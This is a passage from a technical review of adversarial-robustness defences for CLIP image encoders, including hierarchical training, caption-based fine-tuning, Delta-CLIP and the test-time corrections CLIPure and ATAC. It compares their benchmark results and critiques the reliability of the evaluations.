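Dong and colleagues argue that earlier defences are weak against superclass attacks, but under AutoAttack their TeCoA model was more accurate on superclasses (47.20%) than on the original classes (37.62%). Its accuracy on the original classes was 46.58% when the images had been attacked at the superclass level, so those attacks did less damage there than direct ones. The argument for superclass attacks therefore depends on how much they improve training.

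Write $\phi_c^l$ for the averaged image embedding of class $c$ at level $l$, and $\psi_c^l$ for its text embedding. Level 0 holds the original classes. The probability of the correct class at each level is

$$p_c^l=\frac{e^{-d(\phi_c^l,\psi_c^l)}}{\sum_k e^{-d(\phi_c^l,\psi_k^l)}+\sum_{j}e^{-d(\phi_c^l,\psi_j)}}$$

The second sum in the denominator covers classes one level up or down that have no direct link to $c$. Training then minimises the worst total loss over all levels:

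$$\max_{\delta_X,\delta_T}\sum_{l=0}^{5}\left(1-\frac{l}{6}\right)\left(-\log p_c^l\right)$$

The same perturbation has to work against every level at once, with less weight on the more general levels. Two further penalties keep parents closer to the centre than their children, and class texts closer to the centre than their images. Another penalty keeps each attacked image near its class text, at a distance of 0.05.

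Attacking all levels improves robustness. With attacks on the original classes only, the method reached 60.25% clean accuracy and 40.23% under AutoAttack. A perturbation shared across levels raised these to 62.14% and 42.72%, and added only three minutes to each pass through the data. Using a separate perturbation for each level doubled the training time and reached only 40.88% under AutoAttack.

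### The tree or the curved space

Dong and colleagues explain the benefit of hyperbolic space through the margin, which can grow without limit near the surface of the ball. With their distance, the margin there approaches

$$\log\frac{1-s_k}{1-s_y}$$

where $s_y$ and $s_k$ are the cosine similarities to the correct text and its rival. This is large only if $s_y$ is close to 1. For the cat photograph, with similarities of 0.28 and 0.25, it is just 0.04. The advantage therefore depends on training the images to lie much closer to their texts than they do in CLIP. The penalty that does this had the largest effect of the additional terms on clean accuracy, raising it from 59.27% to 62.35% when added to the main loss alone.

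The comparison with ordinary, or Euclidean, space also depends on the temperature, because lowering it magnifies Euclidean margins too. Dong and colleagues tested this by tuning the Euclidean version's temperature separately at each level.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 37.62% | 47.20% |
| Tree in Euclidean space | 53.24% | 38.16% | 55.38% |
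| With weights, penalties and tuned temperatures | 57.67% | 39.90% | 56.04% |
| Tree in hyperbolic space | 62.14% | 42.72% | 57.13% |

Adding superclasses alone makes the model more robust on superclasses but hardly changes the results on the original classes. Hyperbolic space adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.8 of robust accuracy over the best Euclidean version, roughly half of the total gain over TeCoA. This is good evidence that hyperbolic geometry helps during training, provided the two versions differ in nothing else. At test time, the method follows the same protocol as earlier defences. If that protocol uses ordinary cosine similarity, an embedding's distance from the centre no longer affects the prediction.

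The tree doesn't have to be accurate. When Dong and colleagues assigned 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to random superclasses, ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 44.59% to 43.10%. Training with a completely random tree would show how much the meaning of the groups matters. Using five different trees, including some based on appearance or practical use, raised average clean accuracy from 62.14% to 62.49% and accuracy under PGD from 44.34% to 45.39%. Using ten trees brought almost no further gain.

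### Results and training cost

Both methods improve on the earlier defences in the same set of experiments. The image attacks in this table have a budget of 1/255. BERT-Attack replaces a word in the class prompt, and Co-Attack alters the image and the text together.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | BERT-Attack | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.90% | 7.21% | 2.69% | – | – |
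| TeCoA | 52.62% | 38.91% | 37.62% | 36.22% | 25.87% |
| PMG-AFT | 57.36% | 39.72% | 38.09% | 37.25% | 26.95% |
| FARE | 59.67% | 37.93% | 37.18% | 35.76% | 25.10% |
| AoS | 61.70% | 43.88% | 42.18% | 40.83% | 30.24% |
| Hierarchical, one tree | 62.14% | 44.34% | 42.72% | 41.78% | 31.76% |

On the 14 unseen datasets, clean accuracy falls by 3.5 points with AoS, 3.1 with the hierarchical method and 5.5 with FARE. Their advantage under text attacks is partly due to the higher clean accuracy of AoS and the hierarchical method. Under BERT-Attack, AoS keeps 66% of its clean accuracy, the hierarchical method 67% and TeCoA 69%.

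The gains carry over to other image encoders. With ViT-L, AoS has 68.41% accuracy on clean images and 43.49% under AutoAttack. The hierarchical method has 68.38% and 44.25%, and FARE has 67.71% and 39.62%. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, AoS and the hierarchical method are both about four points more robust than FARE and about one point more accurate on clean images.

They carry over much less well to larger perturbation budgets. When AoS is trained at 1/255 and attacked with PGD at 2/255, its lead over TeCoA shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.3. Training at a larger budget doesn't restore the lead. With training and test budgets both at 4/255, AoS has 38.49% clean accuracy and 14.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.75% and 14.71% for the hierarchical method and 37.95% and 13.43% for FARE.

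Even those small leads depend on an unusually weak FARE model. When Cui and colleagues trained FARE with the same type of encoder at 4/255, it averaged 47.74% clean and 17.88% robust accuracy over a similar list of datasets. Their attack was shorter, which could explain some of the difference in robustness but none of the ten-point difference in clean accuracy. At 1/255, their FARE model had 61.90% clean accuracy, about the same as AoS, and 38.66% robust accuracy. The robustness gain at 1/255 therefore looks more credible than the gain in clean accuracy.

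The AutoAttack figures also need checking. Undefended CLIP keeps 11.72% accuracy on Caltech-101 in these experiments, whereas Xing and colleagues measured 0.43% with the same budget and type of encoder. A weaker attack could inflate the measured accuracy of every defence in the table, possibly by different amounts.

AoS is also slow to train. In timings by Dong and colleagues, one pass through the data took 131 minutes with AoS, 73 with the hierarchical method, 60 with FARE and 55 with TeCoA. In the original AoS experiments, a pass took 96 minutes. Reducing the hierarchical method's attack from three steps to two cut its time to 54 minutes. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points. At that setting the method takes no longer than TeCoA, so extra computation can't explain its lead.

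## Training on captions instead of class names

AoS and its hierarchical successor use more text than TeCoA, but each of their training images still belongs to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Xing and colleagues argue that such narrow supervision causes much of the lost accuracy. CLIP originally learned from web images and the accompanying text, so their method, AdvFLYP (adversarially finetune like you pretrain), finetunes it on attacked web images and their captions.

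### CLIP's own loss on attacked images

CLIP's training data is not public, so Xing and colleagues took a million random image-text pairs from LAION-400M, an open collection of web images. For a batch of $N=256$ pairs, they solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the contrastive loss from CLIP's pre-training. The text encoder stays frozen, and the attack takes two PGD steps at 1/255. Half of the loss compares each caption with every image in the batch, so the 256 perturbations affect one another and PGD has to optimise them together.

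The wrong answers are now the other 255 captions, which change with every batch. Suppose one photograph has the caption "our kitten asleep on the red sofa" and another has "black cat on a garden wall". TeCoA would pull both image embeddings towards "a photo of a cat", but AdvFLYP has to keep them apart, so colour and setting matter as well as the animal.

On 14 unseen datasets, this basic version reached 54.27% clean accuracy and 34.94% under AutoAttack at 1/255, each nearly three points more than TeCoA. This recovered 2.9 of the 10.7 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA lost. Clean accuracy rose from 34.12% to 44.98% on cars and from 55.79% to 64.72% on food. It fell by 2.3 points on pets, probably because ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, and by 3.2 points on satellite images. AdvFLYP also stayed ahead of TeCoA at twice the training budget, scoring 19.01% under AutoAttack against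 TeCoA's 16.57%.

### Matching outputs and features

Web captions are noisy, and Xing and colleagues worried that attacks based on them would distort the image embeddings. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two regularisers. $L_{logit}$ is the sum of PMG-AFT's two divergence terms, computed over the captions in the batch instead of class names. $L_{feat}$ compares the image embeddings themselves. Let the rows of $R'_\theta$ be the scaled embeddings of a batch of attacked images under the encoder in training. $R'_0$ holds the original encoder's embeddings of the same attacked images, and $R_\theta$ the current encoder's embeddings of the clean ones. The feature term is

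$$L_{feat}=\frac1N\Big[\|R'_\theta-R'_0\|_F+\|R'_\theta-R_\theta\|_F\Big]$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both regularisers have a weight of 1, but the strength of $L_{feat}$ is ambiguous because the paper's pseudocode differs from its formula. The pseudocode computes a distance for each image and averages them, which for a batch of 256 can make the term up to 16 times larger than the formula does.

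Xing and colleagues tested the same terms with AdvFLYP and with TeCoA. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Added terms | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, robust | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27% | 34.94% | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| $L_{logit}$ | 53.86% | 37.40% | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| $L_{feat}$ | 57.50% | 35.01% | 52.31% | 32.94% |
| Both | 55.84% | 37.74% | 54.22% | 33.88% |

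In AdvFLYP, matching outputs improves robustness and matching features preserves clean accuracy. Matching features had shown no benefit in PMG-AFT. Xing and colleagues suggest this is because TeCoA attacks an image with respect to a fixed set of categories, which may not move its embedding very far. An attack based on a web image and its noisy caption may move the embedding much further, and fine-tuning on such distorted embeddings could damage the encoder. Penalising the shift would then matter more for AdvFLYP.

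On 256 ImageNet photographs, the average angle between clean and attacked embeddings was 33.6 degrees for the original CLIP, 6.8 for basic AdvFLYP and 5.6 with both regularisers. The regularisers reduce the shift, but these angles don't show that caption attacks cause larger shifts than label attacks. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, compared the two kinds of attack on 10,000 ImageNet images. The attacked embedding's cosine similarity to the original was almost the same for both, at 0.597 for attacks based on the class label and 0.576 for attacks based on a caption. Their captions described the images accurately, and noisy web captions might behave differently.

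The disagreement with PMG-AFT is also smaller than it looks. In PMG-AFT's own experiments, matching features by cosine distance raised clean accuracy to six points above TeCoA's but lowered robust accuracy by 2.4 points. AdvFLYP compares scaled embeddings, which is close to using cosine distance.

$L_{logit}$ raises TeCoA's clean accuracy by 2.9 points but lowers AdvFLYP's by 0.4. Matching outputs preserves an image's relation only to the texts it is compared with. TeCoA's 1,000 class names resemble the names in the test datasets. AdvFLYP's 256 random captions probably resemble them much less, which would leave more for $L_{feat}$ to preserve in AdvFLYP.

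### Loss, captions or pictures

AdvFLYP changes the loss, the texts and the images together, but several control experiments help separate their effects. Training with the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class prompts gave 51.66% clean accuracy and 31.23% under AutoAttack, no better overall than TeCoA. This setup put the contrastive loss at a disadvantage, because a random batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same class. For each pair, the loss counts one image's prompt as a wrong match for the other, even though the two prompts are identical.

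The captions mattered more than the web images. Xing and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can describe pictures, to caption every ImageNet training image. With these captions and both regularisers, accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.93%, compared with 33.89% for PMG-AFT on the class labels and 37.74% for AdvFLYP on web pairs. They call the improvement from captioning ImageNet limited, but it is 3.0 of the 3.9 points between PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP on web pairs. The test doesn't include clean accuracy.

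They also fine-tuned CLIP without any attacks, on 100,000 web pairs or 100,000 labelled ImageNet images. Average clean accuracy was 62.14% after the web pairs and 60.46% after ImageNet, compared with 62.03% for the original model. Narrow supervision by itself therefore lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, far less than the 10.7 that TeCoA lost. Training on the full ImageNet could lower it more, but most of TeCoA's drop seems to come from training on attacked images.

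When Xing and colleagues increased their web training data from 100,000 to a million pairs, clean accuracy rose from 53.66% to 55.84% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.79% to 37.74%. Larger batches of 512 or 1,024 pairs raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness, perhaps because two PGD steps are too few to optimise so many perturbations together. Fine-tuning the text encoder as well lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points and robust accuracy by 3.9.

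An independent experiment was less favourable to captions. Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 at 2/255 on ImageNet and, separately, on CC3M, a set of about three million web images with cleaned captions. Each method saw the same number of training images on both datasets. TeCoA's average over 16 datasets was 53.38% clean and 30.18% robust after training on ImageNet labels, but 50.89% and 25.90% after training on captions. ImageNet is one of the 16 datasets, which favours the labels, but this can't explain the whole drop in robustness. Robust accuracy on ImageNet would have to fall by 68 points, and it was below 68% after training on labels.

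When both were trained on CC3M images, FARE, which uses no text, beat AdvFLYP, averaging 59.37% clean and 30.14% robust accuracy against AdvFLYP's 57.00% and 28.98%. So captions are not reliably better than labels. One possible reason is that most of the test datasets resemble ImageNet in showing a single main object per picture, while many web images don't.

### Captions added to FARE: QT-AFT

Waseda and colleagues combine captions with FARE instead of replacing it. Their method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), trains on ImageNet with captions of about 50 words from InternVL-2.5-8B, another model that describes images. For an attacked image $x'$ with caption $t$, the loss is

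$$\|f(x')-f_0(x)\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{s(x',t)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x',t_j)/\tau}}$$

with $\lambda=10$. PGD maximises this whole expression, so it looks for an image far from both its original embedding and its caption. Training then brings the image back towards both.

The main ablation replaces the captions with class labels and keeps the FARE term. The results are averages over 16 unseen datasets for ViT-B/16, with training and AutoAttack both at 4/255.

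| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE with class labels | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE with captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Training on captions instead of labels adds 1.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet itself, however, labels do better, with 58.0% clean and 26.9% robust accuracy compared with 51.9% and 19.6% for captions. This supports the argument that training on labels makes the encoder specialise in its training classes.

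The evidence is less clear on which words in the captions matter. Waseda and colleagues credit adjectives and adverbs, because removing them lowered average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%. But captions reduced to nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from naming several things in a picture instead of one. With the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT's clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher than FARE's, but its robust accuracy was 0.9 points lower. The robustness deficit comes from PCAM, the two-class medical dataset. Without PCAM, QT-AFT's robust accuracy is 0.8 points higher than FARE's.

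### Several descriptions per class: SAFT

In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use several descriptions of each class instead of a caption for each image. They found that an attack that makes an image less similar to the usual prompt doesn't always make it less similar to other descriptions of the same class. For images from six animal classes, the attack lowered the similarity to "a photo of a [class]" every time, but to descriptions from a language model only 64.8% of the time.

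Their method, SAFT, therefore attacks the average similarity to a group of descriptions and trains the encoder to restore it. A language model answers the question "What does a [class] look like?" several times. SAFT keeps the five answers whose text embeddings are closest to that of the class name, which is meant to remove false descriptions. If the scaled embeddings of these answers are $\mathbf{t}_{y,1},\dots,\mathbf{t}_{y,5}$, then for an attacked image embedding $\mathbf{r}'$

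$$\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathbf{r}'^\top\mathbf{t}_{y,k}=\mathbf{r}'^\top\bar{\mathbf{t}}_y$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{t}}_y$ is the average description. The attack has only this one vector to aim at. SAFT therefore replaces the class text embedding with a richer one, but doesn't require the image to match every description separately.

The experiments add this change to TGA-ZSR's loss and train ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Without the filter, average accuracy over 15 unseen datasets was 33.64% under 100 rounds of PGD and 54.49% on clean images. With the filter, these figures rose to 35.35% and 55.27%. The filter favours descriptions that resemble the plain class name, so the accuracy of the descriptions seems to matter more than their variety.

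SAFT's robust accuracy is 3.85 points higher than TGA-ZSR's under PGD but only 1.17 points higher under AutoAttack (30.06% against 28.89%). SAFT's robust accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of about one point over three runs, so the AutoAttack lead could partly be chance. Zhang and colleagues also report a ten-point lead over FARE with ViT-L/14, but in that test SAFT's robust accuracies on STL-10, pets and flowers are identical to its clean accuracies. At least some of those figures must be wrong.

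### Text as a guide to which changes matter: TRAG

TRAG (textual response-aware guidance), which Cui and colleagues published in October 2026, uses no written descriptions. It uses class names to work out in which directions an image embedding should not move. Let $\Delta\mathbf{r}$ be the difference between the scaled embedding of an attacked image and the original encoder's scaled embedding of the clean image. TRAG adds to TeCoA's loss the penalty

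$$\lambda\,\Delta\mathbf{r}^\top M_x\,\Delta\mathbf{r}$$

with $\lambda=15$. If $M_x$ were the identity matrix, this would penalise movement equally in all directions, much as FARE does. TRAG instead builds $M_x$ from the frozen text encoder.

1. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, compute how small changes to the numerical input for its words would move its text embedding. A matrix $J_j$ records these responses for class $j$.
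2. Turn the responses into a weight for each direction, $W_j=(J_jJ_j^\top/n_j)^{1/2}$, where $n_j$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the name.
3. For each training image, average the matrices $W_j$ using the original CLIP's class probabilities for the clean image. Then rescale the result to a fixed total weight.

The idea is that if small changes in wording move the text embedding in some direction, that direction probably carries meaning, including differences between classes that are not in the training set. Weighting each direction in proportion to the square root of its mean squared response minimises the average worst-case change in similarity for a fixed total weight. For example, if two directions have mean squared responses of 9 and 1 and the total weight is 2, the best weights are 1.5 and 0.5, in the ratio 3 to 1. The average error is then 9/1.5 + 1/0.5 = 8, compared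 with 10 for equal weights.

The most informative ablation replaces $M_x$ with the identity matrix. For ViT-B/32 at 2/255, this simpler penalty gave 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 59.60% and 35.09% for TRAG. The differences are small, but TRAG's results varied by only a few hundredths of a point between training runs. When Cui and colleagues assigned the matrices to the wrong class names, the results were 58.83% and 34.76%. Assigning them to the correct names therefore adds 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 of robust accuracy.

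Most of TRAG's advantage over TeCoA comes from the identity version of the penalty, which doesn't depend on the text responses. TeCoA had 49.20% clean and 26.33% robust accuracy in the same tests. An encoder trained on plain class labels can therefore keep much more of its clean accuracy without any captions. The feature term that Xing and colleagues added to TeCoA raised clean accuracy by only one point, but it had a much smaller weight, and one of its targets was the original encoder's embedding of the attacked image, which the attack may already have corrupted. Cui and colleagues use the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

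### Delta-CLIP: adversarial training from the start

All these methods repair an encoder that was trained without attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an image encoder on attacked images from the beginning. Their model, Delta-CLIP, uses ViT-H/14, larger than the ViT-L/14 in the biggest FARE experiments. They trained it on DataComp-1B, a public set of over a billion web image-text pairs, using an equal mix of original and machine-written captions.

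Training on attacked images takes a lot of compute because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Wang and colleagues reduced the compute by using small images for most of the training.

| Stage | Image width | Attack during training | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 PGD steps, 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 PGD steps, 4/255 | 512 million |
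| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 PGD steps, 8/255 | 128 million |

The encoder divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image in the first stage has 64 patches, compared with 576 in the last, so it takes far less computation. About 89% of the images went through the first stage. The loss is CLIP's contrastive loss on attacked images, plus a loss for generating captions. The text encoder, which Wang and colleagues had already trained on clean data, stayed frozen. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The encoder processed more than 2,000 times as many images as FARE does in two passes over ImageNet.

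The table compares Delta-CLIP with ViT-L/14 models. The last two columns show averages over nine other datasets, including cars, flowers, textures and satellite images. Robust accuracy is measured on 1,000 images per dataset, using the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Nine others, clean | Nine others, robust |
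|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| Delta-CLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe Delta-CLIP's gain in ImageNet robustness as about 20 points; it is 17.5 points over TeCoA and 24.6 over FARE. The gain is larger on other datasets, and its average accuracy on clean images matches that of undefended CLIP. On cars, Delta-CLIP classifies 88.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 12.7% for FARE.

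Satellite images are again the exception. Delta-CLIP's clean accuracy on them is 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for CLIP, and its robust accuracy is 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for FARE. Training on over a billion varied image-caption pairs from the web did not fix this weakness, which had seemed to come from ImageNet's narrow range of pictures.

The benefit carries over to LLaVA. With Delta-CLIP as its image encoder, LLaVA scored 100.1 on captioning COCO photographs under attack at 4/255, compared with 52.8 with FARE. On clean images it scored 120.1, close to the 121.7 it scored with CLIP's ViT-L/14.

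Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself on images altered to make it predict the wrong next word. Training against attacks at 8/255 raised its VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of the same size from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training failed completely when LLaVA started with the ordinary CLIP encoder. After training, some images altered at 16/255 contain visible fragments of the text that the attacker wants LLaVA to print, so these attacks now work partly by writing the words into the picture.

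### Separating the effect of scale

Delta-CLIP's clean accuracy does not show that a model can become robust without losing accuracy. The normally trained models in the comparison all use the smaller ViT-L/14 and learned from other data, and a larger encoder and better captions would probably make an undefended model more accurate too. OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, reaches 72.8% on ImageNet and 73.4% on the nine other datasets with ViT-L/14. Delta-CLIP is about as accurate, despite being larger and using more data and more detailed images. Robust training may therefore have cancelled most of the accuracy gain that the extra scale would otherwise have brought.

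Differences in image resolution can easily hide such a loss of accuracy. Delta-CLIP uses images 336 pixels wide, a higher resolution than CLIP's ordinary ViT-L/14 uses. On TextVQA, the reading test, LLaVA scored 42.7 with Delta-CLIP and 37.0 with the ordinary ViT-L/14. In another comparison, which used CLIP's 336-pixel version, LLaVA scored 46.1 with CLIP and 45.1 with Delta-CLIP. CLIP was also slightly ahead on VQAv2, at 76.6 against 75.9, despite its smaller encoder.

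On satellite images, the ViT-H/14 that Abad Rocamora and colleagues started from, a normally trained model of the same size as Delta-CLIP, had 72.5% accuracy, almost 35 points more than Delta-CLIP. It was trained on different data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks.

Scale also complicates the comparison of robustness. TeCoA and FARE used a smaller encoder and trained only on ImageNet, at 4/255, while Delta-CLIP's last stage trained at 8/255. Fine-tuning a normally trained ViT-H/14 with FARE on DataComp-1B images would show how much of the gain requires adversarial training from the start. Training the same ViT-H/14 on the same pairs, with the same captioning loss and image sizes but without attacks, would show how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. That run would need about a third of the computation, because most of Delta-CLIP's training uses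 two extra passes per image for PGD.

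## Correcting individual embeddings at test time: CLIPure and ATAC

The defences described so far all train new encoder weights, which also changes the embeddings of clean images. CLIPure and ATAC leave both encoders unchanged and correct each image's embedding instead. Neither method needs training, so neither can overfit to ImageNet. In principle, a clean image can also keep its original embedding.

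### CLIPure and the prompt without a class

Purification means removing an attack's effect from an input before classifying it. Earlier methods mostly purified the pixels, using a generative model to judge how natural an image looks. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies the embedding instead. Its cosine variant, CLIPure-Cos, needs no generative model. It estimates how clean an embedding is from its similarity to "a photo of a.", a prompt that names no class, and then raises that similarity by gradient ascent.

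With $\mathbf{r}$ again for the scaled image embedding and $\mathbf{b}$ for that of the blank prompt, each step computes

$$\mathbf{r}\leftarrow\mathbf{r}+\eta\left[\mathbf{b}-(\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{r}\right]$$

and scales the result back to length one. The bracket is the gradient of the cosine similarity, which is the part of $\mathbf{b}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. CLIPure takes ten steps with $\eta=30$. The image passes through the encoder only once, so classification takes just 1.14 times as long as with ordinary CLIP. A second variant, CLIPure-Diff, estimates cleanness with a diffusion model from the image generator DALL-E 2 and takes about 28 times as long as CLIP.

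The table shows results for ViT-L/14 under the two PGD-based attacks in AutoAttack. The unseen columns are averages over the same 13 datasets used in the FARE experiments.

| Method | Unseen, clean | Unseen, 2/255 | Unseen, 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% |
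| CLIPure-Diff | 70.8% | 64.0% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 65.0% |
| CLIPure-Cos | 73.2% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 72.6% |

If these figures were right, CLIPure-Cos would have more than twice FARE's robust accuracy at 4/255 and lose no clean accuracy at all.

### What the update can change

The formula makes such a result hard to explain. Every step adds some multiple of $\mathbf{r}$ to some multiple of $\mathbf{b}$, so the final embedding is proportional to $a\mathbf{r}+c\,\mathbf{b}$ for two numbers $a$ and $c$. The new margin is then proportional to

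$$a\,m+c\,\mathbf{b}^\top(\mathbf{t}_y-\mathbf{t}_k)$$

where $m$ is the old margin. The added term doesn't depend on what the image shows, except through the size of $c$. It favours whichever class text lies closer to the blank prompt. Suppose that is "cat". With $a$ and $c$ positive, the correction can then repair a cat photograph that an attack has pushed towards "dog", but it makes matters worse for a dog photograph pushed towards "cat".

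The clean results fit this analysis, since a correction that carries so little information about the image should rarely change a prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIPure-Cos with 13 encoders, and clean ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points with every encoder except ViT-L/14. However, a step size of 30, if applied literally, would usually move a unit-length embedding past $\mathbf{b}$ in the first step, so the code presumably scales the gradient in some way the paper doesn't describe.

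Several of the robustness results also suggest that the attack failed. Doubling the attack budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers FARE's accuracy on unseen datasets by 13.5 points, but CLIPure-Cos's by only 1.4. On CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos scores 91.1% at both 4/255 and 8/255. CLIPure-Diff's accuracy on satellite images rises with the budget, from 41.5% to 42.9%, which could not happen if the attack found the worst change. Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack on CIFAR-10 that approximates the gradient of the correction and averages over random draws, but CLIPure-Cos scored higher under it (93.5%) than under AutoAttack.

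*TARO* (2026), a paper on a different purification method, explains what went wrong. CLIPure corrects an embedding with gradient steps that depend on the image, so an adaptive attack has to differentiate through them. If the software treats the inner gradient as a constant, the attack receives an incomplete gradient and searches in the wrong direction. With the complete gradient, AutoAttack at 8/255 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.1% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Cos and from 88.0% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Diff.

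That budget is large. In CLIPure's own tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FARE and TeCoA scored only 8.5% and 10.0%. CLIPure may still have some robustness at 1/255, but the corrected test leaves no reason to trust the published figures at any budget. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies that found the same problem in diffusion-based purification, where AutoAttack overestimated robustness because the attack could not obtain useful gradients.

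### ATAC's drift vectors

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), short for augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction, takes the direction of the correction from the image itself. Flipping or rotating a clean photograph hardly changes its CLIP embedding, but doing the same to an attacked photograph disrupts the attack's carefully chosen pixel changes, so the embedding moves part of the way back to where it was before the attack.

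1. Make five altered copies of the image, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by ±15 and ±30 degrees, and compute their embeddings $\mathbf{r}_1,\dots,\mathbf{r}_5$.
2. Compute the drift vectors $\mathbf{d}_i=\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}$ and their average $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$.
3. Measure how well the drifts agree, using $A=\frac15\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\bar{\mathbf{d}})$.
4. If $A$ exceeds 0.85, replace $\mathbf{r}$ with $\mathbf{r}+7\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ and scale it to length one. Otherwise leave $\mathbf{r}$ alone.

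The paper gives the drifts the opposite sign in both the formula and the pseudocode. This is almost certainly a mistake, because that sign would push the embedding away from the altered copies and further in the direction of the attack, which contradicts the explanation.

For drifts of equal length with pairwise cosine $c$, the agreement is $A=\sqrt{(1+4c)/5}$. Five unrelated drifts ($c=0$) give an agreement of about 0.45, and an agreement of 0.85 requires $c$ to be about 0.65. Clean images usually stay below the threshold because each alteration moves their embeddings in a different direction. In an attacked image, all five alterations weaken the same attack, so the drifts point in similar directions.

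With ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets, ATAC has 60.20% clean accuracy, compared with 62.57% for undefended CLIP. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255, its accuracy is 80.94%. It needs six passes through the encoder instead of one, and took about five times as long as CLIP to run.

### Why attacked images score higher than clean ones

An accuracy of 80.94% on attacked images is higher than the clean accuracy of both ATAC and CLIP. Su and Balogh attribute this to the attack leaking the correct label. PGD usually maximises the loss for that label, so it pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class text, and reversing that movement reveals the label.

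The correction formula shows how. Before the final scaling, the corrected score for class $k$ is

$$\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{t}_k+7\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}^\top\mathbf{t}_k$$

The second term is seven times the average rise in similarity to class $k$ when the image is flipped or rotated. Suppose an attacked cat photograph has similarities of 0.24 to "cat" and 0.27 to "dog", and both average 0.26 over the altered copies. The corrected scores are 0.24 + 7 × 0.02 = 0.38 for "cat" and 0.27 − 7 × 0.01 = 0.20 for "dog". The correct class now has the higher score because the attack had lowered its similarity and the alterations partly restored it. A clean photograph gives no such evidence of the correct class, so an image that CLIP would ordinarily misclassify can be classified correctly after an attack.

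To test this explanation, Su and Balogh varied how much the attack depends on the correct label. The results are averages over six datasets, on which undefended CLIP has about 61% clean accuracy. None of the attacks takes the defence into account.

| Attack on undefended CLIP | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD at 4/255, stopped at the first error | 54.1% |
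| PGD at 4/255, moving the embedding as far as possible without using a label | 37.5% |
| PGD at 4/255, aimed at a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

The attack with the largest budget is the easiest to undo, even though it can damage the image far more. ATAC still helps against the targeted attack, which reduces undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.2%. But changing only the attack's objective cuts ATAC's accuracy to less than half of what it is under standard PGD.

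### When to intervene

Correcting every image would greatly reduce ATAC's clean accuracy. When Su and Balogh lowered the agreement threshold to 0.7 or less, clean accuracy became extremely low. Raising the threshold protects more clean images but leaves more attacked ones uncorrected. A test-time defence has to make this trade-off for each image, rather than once when the encoder is trained. *TTP* (2025) similarly argues that adapting to all inputs in the same way limits accuracy, because clean and attacked images need different treatment.

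Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, studied how to make that decision with random noise. They measured the drift

$$D(x)=\|\mathbf{r}(x)-\mathbf{r}(x+\text{noise})\|_2$$

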